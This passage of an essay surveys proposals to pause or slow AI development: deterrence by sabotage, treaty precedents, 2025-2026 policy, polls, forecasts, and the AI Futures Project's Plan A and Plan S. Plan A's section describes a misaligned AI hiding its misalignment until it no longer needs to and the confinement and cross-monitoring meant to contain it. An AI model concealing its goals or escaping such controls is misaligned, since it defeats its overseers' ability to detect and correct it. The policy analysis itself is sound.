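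The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thinks the threat might be real but not believed. North Korea bet that nobody would go to war to stop it from getting the bomb, and it was right. Hendrycks and colleagues expect well-funded sabotage to delay a project by at least some months, but thezvi isn't confident it would do even that. He also thinks human saboteurs will become less effective as AI systems take over more of the work and check for errors.

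A delay of a few months could still be enough to keep one country from dominating the others, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues want. The American lead over China is only about six and a half months, so a successful attack could wipe out most of it. But the attack would not stop either country from reaching superintelligence later, so MAIM is less suited to preventing the loss of control that MIRI fears.

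In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to make the threats predictable. *The Manhattan Trap* describes a similar danger for any American crash programme. China will keep up if spies can get in and steal the results, and may conclude that it has to attack if they can't.

### Three treaties and what inspectors could see

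The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare partly because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal a country's military weaknesses. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that agreement is easiest when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and when the technology isn't spread throughout the economy. Ordinary AI does badly on both counts, but Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence does well because it would need unusually large data centres and nobody depends on it yet.

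The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the closest precedent for a limit on chips. Inspectors measure nuclear material and monitor more than 700 declared facilities. They missed a secret Iraqi programme that was discovered after the 1991 Gulf War, and they later gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, while President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 might have them by 1975.

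Uranium is easier to control than computing power over the long run, because the computing power needed for a given AI model may fall by a factor of three every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, so the strongest powers gave up little. Limits on AI would require the largest sacrifice from the two countries that lead in AI.

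The **Biological Weapons Convention** took effect in 1975 with no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped launch it and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Countries spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared inspections would expose military and commercial secrets.

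Large data centres are far easier to find than laboratories that grow bacteria. A ban on AI research would be more like the Biological Weapons Convention, since a few people with ordinary computers might be able to break it. MIRI's draft agreement provides for inspectors and protects whistleblowers, which the convention does not, but inspectors can't measure research ideas.

The **Montreal Protocol** of 1987 has worked best. Every country has joined, and together they have ended about 99% of the production and use of the ozone-damaging chemicals it covers. Governments report their own figures, and scientists can check them by sampling the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

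MIRI's plan borrows two features that helped the Montreal Protocol: trade restrictions on countries outside the agreement and money for poorer members. But manufacturers could sell substitutes for the chemicals the protocol banned, and a refrigerator works as well with a different gas, whereas a country that wants military dominance from superintelligence has no obvious substitute. A secret training run also leaves no trace in the air for scientists to measure, as the banned chemicals do.

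### What governments and companies did in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 FLI published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely. Its supporters included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI scientist. A 2023 FLI letter asking for a six-month pause in training attracted more than 30,000 signatures, but no leading company paused.

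By September 2026, some AI companies were calling for restraint. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

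On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies would use internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The U.S. government calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the Chinese government calls them the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November.

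| Measure | Does it limit computing? |
|---|---|
| FLI's statement (October 2025) | No. It is a petition |
| Amodei's proposals (September 2026) | No. They set no ceiling on chips or training |
| OpenAI's pause in training (September 2026) | Yes, but temporarily, at one company and by its own choice |
| White House accord (September 2026) | No |
| US–China dialogue (September 2026) | No |
| American rule on renting chips abroad (November 2026) | Yes, for Chinese companies only |
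| Chip Security Act (before Congress in early December 2026) | No. It would help to track exported chips |
| Moratorium on new data centres, which Sanders has called for | It would, but Congress hasn't adopted it |

Since October, Trump has put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Altman and Brockman have published their warning about losing control, and Amodei has said Anthropic wants a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. None of this restricts how much computing power an American company may use. Trump promised in September never to "stifle" AI, and the only binding rule in the table restricts China. The American government is acting as if it thinks winning is safe, or at least safer than letting a rival win.

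Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that governments have become steadily more worried about losing control of AI, and cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year and the safety institutes that followed. They don't mention that Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The US–China talks are better evidence for their view, because the two governments whose agreement matters most now have a regular chance to discuss the danger.

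### What the polls asked

Americans tell pollsters that they would accept slower AI, but the size of the majority depends on the question.

| Poll of American adults | What it asked about | Support |
|---|---|---|
| FLI (2025) | Not developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever | 64% |
| YouGov (April 2023) | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, after a description of the FLI letter | 69% |
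| Rethink Priorities (2023) | A pause on some AI research, after a mention of people for and against it | 51% |
| Gallup (2025) | Keeping rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" | 80% |

YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for the pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", which probably raised support. FLI's 64% combines people who would wait for proof of safety with people who would never allow superhuman AI, and FLI was campaigning for a ban at the time. Roussel and colleagues say a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the 64%, but the result they cite is that 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, which someone can believe without wanting a ban.

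None of these questions covered whether the United States should stop if China didn't. In the same Gallup survey, 79% of respondents said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

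## How long would a pause have to last, and what would it be for?

Genetic enhancement would need a pause of about 25 years just to produce its first researchers. A child born in 2028 after embryo selection would turn 25 in 2053, and methods that might add dozens of IQ points would take longer. The most detailed plan for slowing AI down, published in July 2026, targets superintelligence in 2040, when that child would be 12. Under that plan, the extra time would be used to get AI to do safety research.

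### Fast and slow forecasts

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments take decisive action. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the non-profit project. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he gave the end of 2028 as his median estimate for when AI would be doing all AI research.

Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AI could outperform one of the top 10% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster said 2047. The institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

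| Forecast | Age of a child born in 2028 | Delay needed for her to reach 25 first |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all AI research, end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) | Under 1 | 24 years |
| Superintelligence without a slowdown, 2030 (AI Futures Project) | 2 | 23 years |
| AI better than top professionals, 2047 (median superforecaster) | 19 | 6 years |
| The same, 2050 (median expert) | 22 | 3 years |

If the fast forecasts are right, enhancement would help only if a pause lasted more than two decades. The experts' answers imply roughly a 60% chance that such AI won't exist by 2050, so the child might well start work in time without any pause. A ten-year pause would move the median date to 2060 and give her seven years to contribute.

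### Benson-Tilsen's reply

Benson-Tilsen concedes that genetic methods are almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it will. He argues that today's AI got most of its skills by imitating huge amounts of human work and still needs far more examples than people do to learn, so researchers may lack some of the ideas they need to build AGI. He also expects AI to speed up coding more than it speeds up the most important research. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help is some evidence against him.

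Even someone who expects AGI soon should leave some probability for later dates, and Benson-Tilsen calculates what that is worth. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, which makes it more likely than not within 14 years. Suppose too that enhancement would make the world safe in 50 years, and that extra work now could cut this to 40. The extra work then saves the world if AGI would have arrived between those two dates:

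0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

This assumes that AGI is fatal if it comes first and that enhancement is certain to work, so the true gain is smaller. The gain also shrinks quickly as AGI gets closer. The last column below adds a halt that starts now, lasts 25 years and leaves the yearly risk unchanged when it ends.

| Chance of AGI each year | More likely than not within | Gain from cutting 50 years to 40, no pause | The same gain with a 25-year pause |
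|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 5 percentage points | 19 points |
| 10% | 7 years | 1 point | 13 points |
| 16% | 4 years | Less than 0.1 points | 6 points |

For anyone who expects AGI within a few years, nearly all the value of enhancement comes from the pause. The last column is too optimistic if the pause leaves a stock of unused chips, because AGI could then arrive sooner after the pause ends.

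Benson-Tilsen also thinks a pause needs to be combined with human enhancement. He compares a pause without a long-term plan to bailing water out of a boat without mending the hull. He doubts that, without an enormous investment, methods for enhancing adults would be faster than genetic ones, because each experiment on an adult brain might take months or years, while geneticists can learn from the billions of people already alive.

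### A halt to make people smarter

Yudkowsky and Soares would use a halt to give enhanced researchers years or decades to work on alignment.

In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader said Yudkowsky's top priority after a halt would be to enhance adults, who wouldn't need 20 years to grow up. But someone who co-wrote the 2023 article on editing adult brain cells replied that he now considers it "very overly optimistic". He thinks the idea needs big breakthroughs in gene editing and in delivering the editor to the brain. He expects germline engineering to work sooner, quite likely within a couple of decades.

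If strong germline methods took 20 years to develop, the first people born using them would start work around 2071. A pause that relied on these people would have to last about 45 years, and longer if they then took decades to solve alignment.

### Plan A: slow down and use the AI

The AI Futures Project calls its recommended course Plan A. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of it, describes the main steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

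1. The United States and China take joint control of new AI chips and track down existing ones. The project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
2. They move the chips to data centres that both can inspect. From the early 2030s they let companies train more capable AI, up to a limit that both countries raise together.
3. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as able as the most brilliant people.
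4. Millions or billions of these AIs work on alignment and other problems.
5. Once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, perhaps around 2040, they give them the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

Companies would have to publish their research methods but could keep the finished models secret. This would give them less reason to pay for research, so progress would come mainly from adding chips. The authors prefer progress of this kind because governments can destroy chips but can't take back ideas. If the deal broke down, they would want the data centres built under it destroyed, so some American ones might be put in Mongolia, where China could easily bomb them.

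Plan A would therefore let the chip supply grow enormously, while most of the proposals discussed so far would restrict it. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037.

AI's advantage over human enhancement is that it could do much more work. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade, but he thinks a billion trustworthy AIs, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, might do it in a few years. They would do 100 billion years' worth of human thinking every year, whereas using embryo selection in every American IVF cycle might add 250 very able children.

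All that thinking is useful only if people can trust it. Kokotajlo warns that a misaligned AI might realise it was misaligned and hide this until it no longer had to. Plan A's main protection is confinement. The data centres' network connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. Alexander admits that this wouldn't contain a superintelligence. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A.

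### Why not wait longer?

Alexander thinks governments should finish within a decade or two, mainly because he expects any deal to fall apart eventually. A country might also use hidden chips to build superintelligence in secret, which the project estimates would take more than ten years. And better methods might eventually let people train dangerous AI on an ordinary university's computers.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the project's own analysis gives the deal about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If that rate of failure stayed constant, the deal would have about a 20% chance of surviving for 25 years and 5% for 45. A deal might become more secure as governments got used to it, but these odds are a serious problem for any plan that depends on children who haven't been born.

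### Plan S and the readers' questions

The project also sketches a full shutdown, Plan S. People could keep using existing AI, but governments would stop the training of more capable models and ban research into better methods. One author told readers that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". The authors' main objection is that it would probably break down eventually and the race would restart. Under Plan A, people would at least have spent the time using more capable AI to study safety.

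A reader asked why Plan S left out human enhancement. An author answered that he had written Plan S in less detail than Plan A and considered enhancement less important than other people did. He said that better public debate or reliable lie detectors might also prepare the world for superintelligence, while enhanced people might build it faster. He had also been reluctant to raise a topic that would anger many readers unless he thought it was important.

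The reader replied that people should use the extra time for enhancement. He argued that if everyone's IQ were 45 points lower, nobody would have noticed the danger, so a world with IQs 45 points higher would probably have options we can't imagine. The author said he had been picturing a few child geniuses. He thought raising everyone's IQ that much would take at least 40 years even if everything went extremely quickly, and was very unlikely within 60. He added that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic already have very high IQs and are racing to build AI.

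The author's timetable is a good answer to the hope of enhancing everyone, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky and Soares, who need a large group of researchers and could get one in a single generation. His point about OpenAI and Anthropic is also somewhat weaker under a halt, because enhanced graduates couldn't take jobs building more powerful AI. They could still work on theory in private, which inspectors would find much harder to stop.

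Another reader asked why ten years of help from brilliant AI wouldn't also produce a way to enhance people. The authors agreed that they had probably missed some important technologies. AI might speed up laboratory work a great deal, but it couldn't shorten childhood, so only adult enhancement could make much difference by 2040.

In a separate exchange, a reader suggested destroying many existing chips, the most advanced fabs and the EUV machines, and breaking up the teams that know how to build them. He thought that if the deal then failed, rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to negotiate another deal. An author said this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but he wasn't sure. He worried about a secret project with 100,000 chips. That would be a tiny share of the world's computing under Plan A, but it could give a country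 a decisive lead if nearly everyone else had given up their chips.

The reader thought a country that had just blown up its own EUV machines would be too afraid of AI to try a secret project. He put the chance that spies would find one at over 70%, and said most of its chips would break after about five years. The chips may last longer than that, since Meta plans to keep some older data centres running longer than it had intended. His stronger argument is that a secret superintelligence would be less dangerous without large data centres and armies of robots to take over.

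He was also hopeful about a very long pause. France and Germany were enemies a century ago and are now allies. He thought the great powers might become friendlier in the same way over the next hundred years, especially with "some genetic engineering in the meantime".

### When would it end?

The table compares these plans. Yudkowsky and Soares speak only of years or decades, so the lengths in the last row are estimates based on the lead times above.

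| Plan | Length of the pause | What the time is for | What would end it | If it collapsed early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Slower progress from about 2030, then a pause from the mid-2030s to about 2040 | Safety research by AI as able as top human experts | Great confidence that the AIs are aligned | Governments destroy the new data centres, but everyone keeps the published methods |
| Plan S | Indefinite | Preparing the world for superintelligence in general | No fixed condition | The race restarts, perhaps with more and better chips |
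| Dismantling the chip industry | Decades, perhaps a century | Political progress and perhaps enhancement | A more peaceful world | Countries need 10 to 20 years to rebuild |
| A halt for enhancement (Yudkowsky and Soares) | At least 25 years, or about 45 for stronger methods | Raising enhanced researchers, who then work on alignment | A solution to alignment | The race restarts while the enhanced children are too young to help |

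The date in Plan A is a target, and governments could continue the pause indefinitely if alignment were still unsolved in 2040. Alexander would accept a wait until 2100 if aligned AIs advised it. By then a second generation of enhanced researchers could be at work, so a long delay to Plan A might give enhancement the time it needs.

Somebody would still have to decide that alignment was solved. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would monitor each other's computing but not how they would make decisions together. The United States might believe that the AIs were safe while China didn't, and each would suspect the other of arguing from self-interest. A halt for enhancement would face the same problem, because ordinary officials would have to judge the work of researchers much cleverer than themselves. They could at least ask other enhanced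 people to check it, who would have reason to be honest because they would die too if the work was wrong.
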